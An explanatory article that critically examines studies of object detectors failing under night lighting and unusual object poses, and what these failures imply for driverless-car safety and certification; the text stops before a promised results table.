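# Detector Failures Under New Lighting and Object Pose as Evidence About Driverless-Car Safety

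## How do cars detect people and objects, and what can change?

A car that brakes or steers by itself needs a perception system, the sensors and software that detect what is around the car and where. Cameras supply much of this information, and neural networks interpret their images. Engineers train these networks on many thousands of street scenes in which people have already marked the pedestrians, cars and signs, adjusting the networks until their output matches the marks. The networks make more errors on images unlike the training examples, such as those of a dark street or a person lying on the ground. These errors come up regularly in the argument over whether driverless cars need official approval before they carry the public.

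### Following one pedestrian

The survey *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb at night, about 40 metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h.

Light from the headlamps bounces off a pedestrian's coat and passes through the camera's lens onto a grid of pixels, each of which counts photons for the length of one exposure. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports a count of only a few dozen photons per pixel across large parts of a night scene, for a camera with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N varies by about √N. At 36 photons the variation is 6, or 17 per cent, so a coat 10 per cent darker than the road behind it cannot reliably be told apart from the road using any single pixel.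 At 10,000 photons the variation would be 1 per cent.

The image then goes to a detector, a model that finds objects and gives each one a bounding box (a rectangle drawn tightly round it), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. A classifier gives only one label to the whole image, so it could return "person" for this frame without locating the pedestrian. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, person, car and so on. This gives her outline but does not by itself separate her from a friend walking beside her.

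A detection box in a single frame doesn't show how fast or in what direction a person is moving. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame, often with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the person should be next and corrects the prediction when the new detection arrives. Another module then extrapolates the person's path. Stratil and colleagues point out that detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction.

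Most driverless cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures speed well. Combining data from different sensors is called sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software merges their detections; *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a working example with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American driverless taxi service, merges the sensor data earlier. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. The industry first relied on separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians or telling when a light turns green; Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026)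 explains why the company now prefers fewer, larger models. A driverless car may therefore have no exact equivalent of the stand-alone camera detectors studied in research.

Planning now has to choose a path and speed, and control has to apply the brakes in time. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much road that takes at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. On a slippery road (friction μ = 0.3), the braking distance v²/(2μg) rounds up to 12 metres. A processing time of 0.4 seconds adds 4 metres, the distance from rear axle to bumper another 4, and a safety margin 2, which makes 22 metres in total. The woman at 40 metres therefore leaves the system 18 metres, or about two seconds, in which to find her. If the detector misses her in one frame, it still has most of that time left, but it has to find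 her before the two seconds run out.

Waymo also runs a separate onboard check, which tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This helps if the planner has chosen a bad path. It may not help if the woman was never detected, because Waymo says the check depends partly on the objects its main model outputs, and a person missing from that list could be missing from the check too.

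### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The two never match exactly, so researchers measure their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU above 0.5 usually counts as a match. If a hand-drawn box is 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, a detector's box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels the two boxes cover. Its IoU is 0.67, so it counts as a correct detection. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.43 and the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a car might well have braked just the same.

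The miss rate is the fraction of real pedestrians without a matching box, and it depends on the threshold. The figures below are invented and describe a detector run on ten images that contain ten pedestrians in total.

| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarms per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 0.2 | 80% |
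| 0.2 | 9 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 finds three more people but also adds six false detections. The detector still misses the tenth pedestrian because it never gave that person a box with a score above 0.2.

Precision, in the last column, is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real objects found, or one minus the miss rate. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that varying the threshold across its full range traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for one class of object. The mean over all classes is mean average precision, or mAP, usually given out of 100. mAP is a convenient summary but a poor guide to performance at any single threshold. For example, a fall in mAP from 40 to 20 does not mean that a detector misses twice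 as many people at the threshold a car would use.

False alarms matter because a car that brakes for objects that aren't there is a hazard. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. For a camera running at ten frames a second, that is an average of one false alarm per second before tracking or other sensors filter any out.

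Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold a safety engineer would want, where a detector misses the fewest nearby pedestrians. They trained 44 detectors and tested them on CityPersons, a standard set of street images. "Nearby" meant clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, roughly how tall a 1.7-metre person appears at 22 metres. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of the 348 people in this group, or 0.29 per cent. At the threshold where it missed the fewest, every detector also produced at least 0.48 "ghost detections" per image, meaning false boxes unrelated to any pedestrian.

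Those miss rates are good, and much lower than the headline scores on the same images, which ran from about 9 to 12 per cent. The headline score is an average over several thresholds and depends mostly on distant pedestrians. It is therefore hard to judge the danger to people in front of the car from a published miss rate without knowing which people it covers and at what threshold.

### New lighting and new pose

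A training set is a sample from some distribution P(X, Y), where X is an image and Y the correct answer for it. Training looks for a predictor f that keeps the average error on the sample small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures the error on one example. A low average on the sample is good evidence of a low error on new images only if the new images come from the same distribution P. If they come from a different one, this is called distribution shift. In the cases that matter here, only the images change, and the right answers stay the same. For example, a pedestrian should still be labeled as a pedestrian at midnight.

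*SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, measured the effect in a driving simulator, where the time of day could be changed while everything else stayed the same. A common detector trained only on clear daytime scenes had an mAP of 46.9 on such scenes, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, and 15.4 at night. A segmentation model's mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 83.6 to 42.8. The images were simulated and the training set was deliberately narrow, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about production cars, whose makers will have trained them on night driving.

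"New lighting" covers several different things:

- Darkness reduces the number of photons and so raises the noise.
- Glare does the opposite to part of the image. A headlamp can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark road beside it, more than most sensors can record in a single shot, and pixels that receive too much light saturate: they all return the same maximum value. Light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over neighbouring parts of the picture, an effect called flare.
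- Flashing lights, such as those on an ambulance, add a change over time. The same object can be well exposed in one frame and washed out in the next, so a detector may gain and lose it in step with the flash.

"New pose" also covers several kinds of change. An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera, described by three numbers for position and three for rotation. A van on its side has an unusual orientation. Mounting the camera higher or tilting it changes the pose of everything in view, including the road and buildings, and Sun and colleagues list camera orientation among the shifts in their dataset. Posture is different from pose because it changes the body's shape. Rotating a standing person doesn't produce the shape of someone crouching or seated in a wheelchair.

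Posture can also affect whether a person is counted. The most widely used subset of CityPersons excludes anyone under 50 pixels tall. At 22 metres, where a standing adult is 190 pixels tall, a person lying across the road with a body 30 centimetres high would be about 34 pixels tall.

### Lost signal and unfamiliar input

These failures have two causes, which need different repairs. One is a lost signal, where the sensor did not record enough information for the model to recognise the object. The other is an unfamiliar input, where the image contains the information but the model has not learned to use it.

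Glare gives the clearest examples of lost signal. Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist at night with a phone camera and simulated the same camera's view of a motorcyclist, lengthening both exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Longer exposures made the riders easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlights behind them masked a large part of them, so no exposure suited the whole scene. The same conflict arises by day. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) notes that a short exposure, chosen to keep a bright sky from saturating, makes cars in shadow harder to see.

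Changing either the sensor or the model while keeping the other fixed can distinguish between these causes. If the same model does better with a better sensor, the original sensor was losing signal. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports this result for a sensor whose pixels reset when they fill up and keep counting. Under extreme saturation, existing detectors did better on this sensor's images than on ordinary ones, without retraining. If the camera stays the same and the model improves after training on night images, the input was only unfamiliar to the model.

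An overturned van in daylight is almost purely a case of unfamiliar input, since every pixel is well exposed. Darkness usually both makes the input unfamiliar and removes information. A noisy image of the woman in the dark coat still holds some information, and a network trained on noisy images can extract more of it than one that was not, up to a limit set by the amount of light the camera captured. The fall from 46.9 to 15.4 in the simulator is not enough by itself to determine how much of the loss came from each problem.

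### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The consequences of a miss depend on who is responsible for noticing it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, defines the standard levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, features steer, control speed or do both while a human supervises. Under the standard, a Level 2 feature is expected to miss some events, and the driver is responsible for catching them. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 does not require anyone to be ready. Driverless cars belong at Level 4, or at Level 5 if they could drive wherever a competent human can.

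Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision with a pedestrian, falls outside Levels 1 to 5 because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. If PAEB misses the woman in the dark coat, an attentive driver may still stop. In a driverless taxi, the rest of the automated system has to catch the error. Waymo's driverless taxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and California had about 357,000 driverless rides a week that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

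Every system at Levels 1 to 4 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, light, weather and speeds in which its makers designed it to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A detector that fails in the dark creates no night-time risk in that vehicle, as long as it is driven only in daylight. Unusual poses are harder to exclude than darkness, because a person could fall over on any street.

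### From a failed test to a case for certification

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that "self-driving car systems struggle to perform under conditions different to those of training", and named light, weather and object pose as examples. They called this a roadblock to using machine learning in critical applications. For the claim about cars, they cited one earlier study each for light, weather and pose. Their own experiments tested only image classifiers, on datasets that included rotated digits.

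Detectors fail on test images with new lighting or new poses. One could argue from this that a car that depends on such a detector is unsafe, and that an authority should therefore require certification before deployment. Certification here means a formal finding that the perception system meets set requirements before the public rides in the car or walks in front of it. Concluding that the car is unsafe requires showing that the detector in the study resembles the one on the road, that the conditions lie within the car's operational design domain, and that the miss lasts long enough, across frames and sensors, that the car can no longer brake in time. Justifying certification also requires showing that an examiner could find such failures beforehand, and that requiring the examination would prevent more harm than the alternatives.

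## What did the most-cited studies test?

The remark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about self-driving cars comes from the opening paragraph of their paper. They kept the sentence unchanged in the 2021 conference version, and others have since written much the same. For example, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) also uses self-driving cars in unfamiliar light or weather to introduce the problem.

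Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cited *Dark Model Adaptation* by Dai and Van Gool (2018) on light, *Strike (with) a Pose* by Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) on pose, and *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations* by Volk, Müller and colleagues on weather. The weather study tested detectors on street photographs with simulated rain and on real rainy images. None of the three studies tested a car. The light and pose studies used networks from between 2012 and 2018, so their scores are no guide to what a current network can do.

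In their introduction, Dai and Van Gool cite trouble at night and in bad weather as one of the big reasons automated cars had not gone mainstream, but they offer no data for this. In theirs, Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, hit a white truck against a bright sky. They suggest that the view might have been unlike the training data, but they did not test this. The sentence about self-driving cars therefore reflects the motivation of these studies more than their results.

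### A daytime network on night streets

Dai and Van Gool tested whether a network trained with daytime labels could learn to handle night scenes without labelled night images for training. Labelling every pixel of a street image by hand is slow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *ACDC* an average of 3.3 hours per image for scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

They took RefineNet, a semantic segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images from European cities. They drove through Swiss cities and suburbs five times with a GoPro, recording from daylight through dusk into full night. From the night frames they picked 50 varied scenes by hand and labelled them with the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as road, person, car and train. If a region was too dark for an annotator to be sure of its class, they left it unlabelled and didn't score it.

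The daytime network's mean IoU on these 50 images was 35.2. The score covers only what a person could still make out in the recorded image, so it mostly reflects the effect of unfamiliar input and leaves out much of the effect of lost signal. Mean IoU also counts all 19 classes equally, so a poor result on trains lowers it as much as a poor result on people. It cannot be converted into a miss rate for pedestrians.

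To improve the network, Dai and Van Gool used the fact that night falls gradually. Astronomers divide twilight by how far the sun is below the horizon: civil twilight lasts until 6 degrees, nautical until 12 and astronomical until 18. A street in civil twilight still looks much like a street by day, so the daytime network should label it fairly well. The procedure was:

1. Run the daytime network on the civil twilight images and keep its output as labels, errors included.
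2. Retrain a copy of the network on the daytime images with their human labels and the civil twilight images with their machine labels.
3. Use the new network to label the nautical twilight images, add these to the training set and retrain.
4. Do the same with the astronomical twilight images, then test the result at night.

In the first round of retraining, the network φ minimises

(1/n₀) Σ ℓ(φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n₁) Σ ℓ(φ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ)

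The left-hand sum runs over the n₀ daytime images and their human labels y. The right-hand sum runs over the n₁ civil twilight images and their machine labels ŷ. The weight λ sets how much the twilight images count. Dai and Van Gool use λ = 1, which gives both groups of images equal influence. Each later round adds another sum of the same form. Every round keeps the daytime images because only their labels are known to be right.

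| Training images | Mean IoU on the 50 night images |
|---|---|
| Day only | 35.2 |
| Day and civil twilight | 38.6 |
| Day, civil and nautical twilight | 39.9 |
| Day and all twilight, in three steps | 41.6 |
| Day and all twilight, in one step | 39.1 |

In the one-step version, the daytime network labelled all the twilight images at once, including the darkest, without first being adapted to dusk. Dai and Van Gool attribute the lower score to extra errors in the labels for the darkest images. Their explanation is reasonable, but a gap of 2.5 points on 50 images is weak evidence for it.

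The rise from 35.2 to 41.6 is good evidence that at least 6.4 points of the loss came from unfamiliar input, because only the training changed while the camera and test images stayed the same. Dai and Van Gool expected human labels for night scenes to improve the result further, but wrote that performance was still much worse at night than by day.

### How much of the gap was darkness?

Dai and Van Gool did not report a daytime score. *RefineNet* (2016), which introduced the network, gives 73.6 for the same architecture on the Cityscapes test images. The gap between that and 35.2 suggests that darkness lowered the network's score by 38 points, or more than half.

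The two scores differ in more than lighting. The 73.6 comes from images in the same collection as the training set, and the network's designers averaged its predictions over several image sizes, which usually raises the score. The 35.2 comes from images taken in other cities with another camera. The network would probably have lost some of the 38 points in Zurich even in sunny daytime conditions.

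Sakaridis and colleagues provide a better comparison. They recorded fog, rain, snow and night separately in Switzerland, also with a GoPro, and tested a RefineNet trained only on Cityscapes on 500 images of each. It scored lowest at night, with 29.0, compared with 52.6 in rain, 46.4 in fog and 43.3 in snow. The rain, fog and snow images were all taken in daytime. If a dry day with this camera is at least as easy for the network as a rainy one, and no easier than Cityscapes, where it scored 73.6, then its dry daytime score would lie between 52.6 and 73.6. Darkness would therefore lower its score by about 24 to 45 points, a range that can't be narrowed much further.

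Networks that scored higher by day did not always score higher at night, either. HRNet, a newer network, reached 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 20.6 on the night images when trained on daytime scenes alone.

The 35.2 figure is slightly uncertain. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), a follow-up from the same laboratory, lists the same daytime network at 31.5 on the same test set and the twilight method at 36.1, which reduces the gain from 6.4 points to 4.6. It also describes the labels on the 50 images as coarse, whereas Dai and Van Gool called them fine. The twilight method scores higher than the daytime network in both papers, but the exact scores are not reliable.

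Researchers still test on the 50 images, so the scores show how much methods have improved. The 2019 method reached 45.6, and *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 59.3. The old RefineNet also improved with labelled examples. After Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on 1,600 labelled images of bad conditions, its score on their night images rose from 29.0 to 55.5.

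### Searching for poses that fail

Alcorn and colleagues used images from a 3D renderer, software of the kind that draws scenes for computer games. With a renderer, they could show objects in unusual positions, such as a school bus upside down, without using the real objects. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept 30, mostly vehicles but also objects such as a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella.

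Their main target was Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The search looks for a pose that makes the classifier as confident as possible in a chosen wrong answer:

w* = arg max_w f_t(R(w; φ))

Here w is the object's pose, written as six numbers, and φ (unrelated to the network φ above) is everything the search holds fixed: the object's shape and surface, the light, the camera and the background. R renders the image, and f_t is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label t. If the object is a fire engine and t is "fireboat", the search looks for the pose in which the classifier is most likely to label the fire engine "fireboat".

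The most successful version changed each pose parameter slightly, redrew the image, measured how the probability of the chosen wrong label changed, and moved the pose in the direction that raised it. After 100 such moves, it had produced that label in 92 per cent of attempts for the median pair of object and label, compared with 78 per cent for random search. These targets were fairly easy, because the classifier had already given the same labels to the object by mistake in other poses.

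Because a search of this kind targets poses that cause errors, it can show that they exist but not how common they are. To estimate how common they are, Alcorn and colleagues dropped the search objective and drew three million random poses for each object.

As a baseline for the random poses, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 36 ordinary views of each object, all upright, at three distances and at 30-degree intervals around a full circle. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23 per cent of them correctly, slightly better than its 77.45 per cent on real ImageNet photographs. The higher score is not very surprising, because they had chosen the 30 models partly for being easy for the classifier to recognise. It still rules out the objection that the network couldn't recognise computer-rendered objects. On the random poses, the median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent.

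### What the "97 per cent" figure counts

Alcorn and colleagues state in their abstract that neural networks misclassify 97 per cent of the pose space of objects they readily recognise in ordinary poses. That figure is correct for the median object, which was misclassified in 96.91 per cent of poses. The share of poses classified correctly ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for an umbrella. The mean across all 30 objects was 7.1 per cent, so the mean error was 93 per cent. Apart from a motor scooter, no vehicle was classified correctly in more than 5.2 per cent of poses.

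How the researchers chose the poses matters more. They drew each of the three rotation angles evenly from the full circle. In half of the resulting vehicle images, the roof points below the horizontal. Fewer than one in a hundred shows the vehicle within 10 degrees of upright, as nearly every vehicle on a road is. The 97 per cent figure therefore mostly describes overturned and steeply tilted objects.

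Distance also affected the results. The ordinary views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera. The random poses spread it evenly over a range 28 units deep, so in most of them it was farther away and looked smaller. Alcorn and colleagues found that the correct answers were heavily concentrated among objects near the camera. Some of the drop from 83 to 3 per cent must therefore come from the objects' smaller size rather than their orientation.

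The scoring was also strict. ImageNet has separate classes for minivan, minibus, moving van, police van and beach wagon, and mistaking one for another counts as an error, though it would hardly matter for a braking decision. When Alcorn and colleagues tested a ping-pong ball, the error rate was 48 per cent, but many of the wrong labels were sensible ones such as "golf ball". Confusion between similar classes can't explain most of the errors on the main set, however, because the wrong labels covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, most of which are not vehicles.

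Alcorn and colleagues placed all the random poses against plain grey to test recognition of the object itself, since a classifier can sometimes guess the object from the background alone. They also found failures against real background photographs and argued that a background would not change their main findings. They may well be right that failures would still occur, but the effect on the percentage of failures is less clear, because a road surface and traffic could make recognition easier or harder.

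Alcorn and colleagues checked that the failures were not an artefact of the renderer. They collected 150 real photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and recreated each pose with a 3D model. Where the photograph looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures, the model also misclassified 98.3 per cent of the recreations. They also searched ImageNet's training pictures, about 1,300 per class, and found none that resembled the failing poses they examined. Both results support the idea that odd poses are a real weakness and that the cause is unfamiliar input. Neither gives a failure rate for real scenes, because the team chose only photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

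### Small turns and changes of light

The classifier was also sensitive to small movements. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one of the six numbers describing the pose at a time, trying 100 new values for each. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8.02 degrees in pitch (nose up or down), 9.17 degrees in roll (leaning sideways) and 10.31 degrees in yaw (turning left or right). Shifting the object sideways by 2 pixels or changing its apparent size by 5.4 per cent could also cause an error.

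The 8-degree figure for how far a bus can turn before the classifier fails comes from starting poses in the random sample, where correct answers were rare and the classifier's typical confidence in them was only 0.41. The classifier was probably already close to failing on many of these poses. On the upright views, it kept its 83 per cent accuracy through a full circle of yaw. The small angles show how inconsistent the classifier was among strange poses, and they don't apply to a vehicle standing normally on its wheels.

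The study's lighting comparison is less informative than it looks. Alcorn and colleagues tested the random poses under bright, medium and dark lighting. For each object, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two lighting settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. They concluded that accuracy was consistently low and that changing the light would not remove the problem with poses.

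That conclusion is sound, but the numbers don't show that light hardly matters. Accuracy of around 3 per cent has almost no room to fall, and 2.29 points is about three quarters of 3.09. The dark setting also only dimmed the same clean white light, shining straight down, and the renders had none of the photon noise, headlamp flare or saturated pixels that make real night images difficult. A better test would have compared the three settings on the upright views, where accuracy had room to fall.

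### From classifier to detector

The finding most relevant to driving concerns YOLOv3, a detector trained on everyday photographs with boxes around objects from 80 classes. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, with 1,350 poses for each of 13 objects that both networks had classes for. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5 per cent of these poses.

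For comparison, the detector was right on 93.80 per cent of the ordinary upright views of those objects, and on 81.03 per cent of a small sample of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The large drop from 81.03 to 24.5 per cent shows that the two networks shared a weakness despite their different designs, training images and tasks.

YOLOv3 was tested only on images that another network had already misclassified, so the sample left out the easy cases. The scoring also checked only the labels, not the positions of the boxes. If YOLOv3 drew a box around an overturned bus and labeled it a truck, that counted as a failure, although a planner could have used the box. The result therefore doesn't show that the detector misses three quarters of objects in odd poses. Measuring that would require counting the objects with no box at all.

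The results by object differ so much that the average is not very informative:

| Object | Poses YOLOv3 labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| School bus | 0.30% |
| Moving van | 1.11% |
| Street sign | 25.04% |
| Umbrella | 67.19% |
| Jeans, counted as "person" | 69.85% |

In the last row, a pair of jeans stands in for a person because the 30 objects included no model of one, and the detector was counted as correct if it labeled the jeans "person". The study therefore provides no evidence about people who are crouching, lying down or sitting in a wheelchair. The detector failed far more often on vehicles than on the jeans, but pedestrians are the greater worry on a city street.

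### Retraining on the failures

Alcorn and colleagues then tried to fix these failures by training AlexNet, an older classifier, on ImageNet plus 1,300 of the failing images for each of the 30 objects. They tested it on new random poses of the same objects and on seven objects from the same classes that were not in its training data, such as a different model of the same type of vehicle.

The median error fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent on the 30 familiar objects, but only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent on the seven new ones. The network had learned to recognise the familiar 3D models from any angle and had learned very little about what vehicles in general look like from underneath.

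This experiment is too small to show that collecting failures and training on them doesn't work, although results like it are sometimes the most quoted because they suggest this. The network saw only one object from each class in odd poses. Alcorn and colleagues point out that it may have used the grey background to tell the added images from ordinary photographs, or relied on surface details that were enough to separate just 30 objects. They thought many more 3D models might help, but no suitable public collection existed at the time. The training did reduce high-confidence errors on the new objects, from 48.2 to 33.3 per cent.

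### How often do odd poses occur?

To turn any of these error rates into a figure for driving, it is necessary to know how often a car meets an object in an odd pose. If q is the share of encounters that involve one, the average error is

E = (1 − q) × e_ordinary + q × e_odd

The study's rates for the classifier are 16.77 per cent on ordinary views and 96.91 per cent on random poses. Suppose that one encounter in a thousand involves an odd pose. This is an invented figure, but it will do for an example. Then

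E = 0.999 × 16.77 + 0.001 × 96.91 = 16.85 per cent

The odd poses add about 0.08 percentage points to the average error. Quoting the 97 per cent error rate as if it applied to a road assumes that every object there is in an odd pose.

However, the small average is also misleading. In a million encounters, 1,000 would involve an odd pose, and the classifier would get 969 of those wrong. Someone choosing between models by average error would barely notice these errors. Another model that did 0.1 points better on ordinary views but failed on every odd pose would have an average error of 16.75 per cent and would look like the better model.

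Averages also give every error the same weight, however harmful it is. Calling a parked minivan a minibus does no damage, but failing to recognise an overturned lorry across a motorway could kill someone. Suppose an error on an odd pose were 100 times as likely to cause a crash as an error on an ordinary one (another invented figure). Odd poses would then make up a thousandth of the encounters but account for more than a third of the crashes.

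Errors caused by pose are also likely to persist, because an overturned lorry is still on its side in the next frame. A network that fails because of random noise in one image may recover a tenth of a second later, but one that fails because of pose could keep failing for the whole two seconds in which the car still has room to stop.

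## How much worse do detectors perform in new lighting?

Dai and Van Gool tested a segmentation network, but newer studies have tested detectors on day and night images. A few of these studies compare the same detector trained with and without night examples. The loss at night ranges from a few percentage points to more than half the score. Training data explains much of that range, and differences between the day and night test images explain some of the rest.

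### What darkness does to the image

On an unlit road, a car's headlamps may be the only light on a pedestrian. The intensity of that light and the area the pedestrian covers in the image both fall with the square of the distance. The number of photons the camera collects from the pedestrian therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, so it is a sixteenth as large at 80 metres as at 40.

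Noise can hide a dark coat in any single pixel, but a network can average over neighbouring ones. At 36 photons per pixel, a block of 10 by 10 pixels holds 3,600 photons and varies by only 1.7 per cent, so a coat 10 per cent darker than the road stands out. Averaging loses little detail at 22 metres, where an adult is about 190 pixels tall. At 100 metres, the same adult is about 42 pixels tall and 12 wide, and averaging would leave only a column of four blocks. Noise therefore causes errors at short range mainly because the network hasn't been trained to average it out, and at long range mainly because the image holds too little signal.

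A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In 40 milliseconds, a pedestrian 22 metres away crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 centimetres, or about 7 pixels. A network can learn to recognise people with that much blur. But if the car is turning at 30 degrees per second, the whole view shifts by about 50 pixels in the same time, roughly the width of a person, and blur that large destroys image detail.

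Colour also becomes less reliable, because a camera measures it by comparing the light that passes through different colour filters. When 36 photons pass through each of two filters, the ratio between the two counts varies by about 24 per cent. The true colour may be impossible to recover, but people are easy to recognise in black-and-white photographs, so losing colour is a problem for a detector mainly because the images differ from those it was trained on.

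*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large set of European street images, lists low contrast, colour loss and motion blur as the problems with its night recordings. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* describes regions of night images so dark, noisy or blurred that even people cannot tell what they contain.

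### Daytime detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes. Three were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The others were Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, and DETR, which uses a transformer. The 12,424 training images came from *BDD100K* (2018), a collection of mostly American driving footage. The test images were the Swiss scenes of fog, rain, snow and night that Sakaridis and colleagues recorded. The scores below are for YOLO11m, the detector that did best in clear weather. They give average precision out of 100, counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

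| Condition | People | Cars | Mean of people, cars, buses and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 63.9 | 83.1 | 68.2 |
| Fog | 57.3 | 82.6 | 68.8 |
| Rain | 48.8 | 78.4 | 51.7 |
| Snow | 57.5 | 83.5 | 51.6 |
| Night | 41.8 | 65.2 | 31.7 |

The five detectors' mean scores fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night, compared with 19 to 35 per cent in rain and at most 3 per cent in fog.

The 54 per cent drop at night overstates the problem. Buses and trucks make up half of the mean, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, against 829 people and 2,000 cars. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks. For people and cars alone, its mean score fell from 73.5 to 53.5, a drop of 27 per cent. Its score on buses had already fallen by more than half in daytime rain and snow, so darkness can't fully explain its low score on them at night. Swiss buses may look different from American ones.

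The result for people is more reliable. YOLO11m's score for them dropped by 35 per cent at night, but by only 10 per cent in fog and in snow. The fog and snow images came from the same country and camera as the night ones. Unless fog or snow makes people easier to detect, the change of country and camera can explain a drop of only about 10 per cent, so most of the night-time drop comes from the night scenes themselves.

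At the confidence threshold that Mahin and colleagues used, YOLO11m found 55 per cent of people by day and 36 per cent at night. These rates count every labelled person, including those far from the car. Precision for people barely changed, at 75 per cent by day and 74 at night, so the detector got worse mainly by missing more people, not by raising more false alarms. *MobileOcc* (2025) also reports more misses than false alarms at night, based on a manual check of 300 frames of footage from a mobile robot.

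Mahin and colleagues also tested whether the confidence scores remained accurate. If a detector gives a hundred boxes a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 for the YOLO detectors in all conditions, but for DETR it rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. This measure includes only the boxes that a detector reports, so the small gap for YOLO does not show that those detectors missed few people.

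Earlier simulator results match the real-image results for night but not for fog. Sun and colleagues found that simulated fog lowered a detector's mAP from 46.9 to 21.0, while real fog made almost no difference to the mean scores of Mahin's detectors. Differences in fog density probably explain much of this gap. Sun and colleagues also compared their detectors on real BDD100K images and found the same ranking and a similar pattern of losses. The simulator is therefore a reasonable guide to which conditions are hard, but not to the size of the loss.

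### The same detector with and without night images

A more useful comparison is between two copies of the same detector, one trained on daytime images and the other on nighttime images. Both sets of images must come from the same camera. *NightOwls*, an early dataset by Neumann, Karg and colleagues, can't be used for this because all 279,000 of its frames, from three countries, were recorded at night.

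In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) studied two pedestrian detectors, Pedestron and YOLO26x, trained on daytime images from the EuroCity Persons dataset. They tested both detectors on the dataset's day and night images, then trained copies further on 4,000 real night images and repeated the night test.

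Their score is the log-average miss rate. It takes the miss rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and averages them geometrically:

LAMR = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉)^(1/9)

The dataset's creators had run a similar experiment in 2018 with Faster R-CNN. They had only a fifth as many night images as day images, so they cut the daytime training set to match. The table gives the log-average miss rate, in per cent, for people more than 40 pixels tall and less than 40 per cent hidden.

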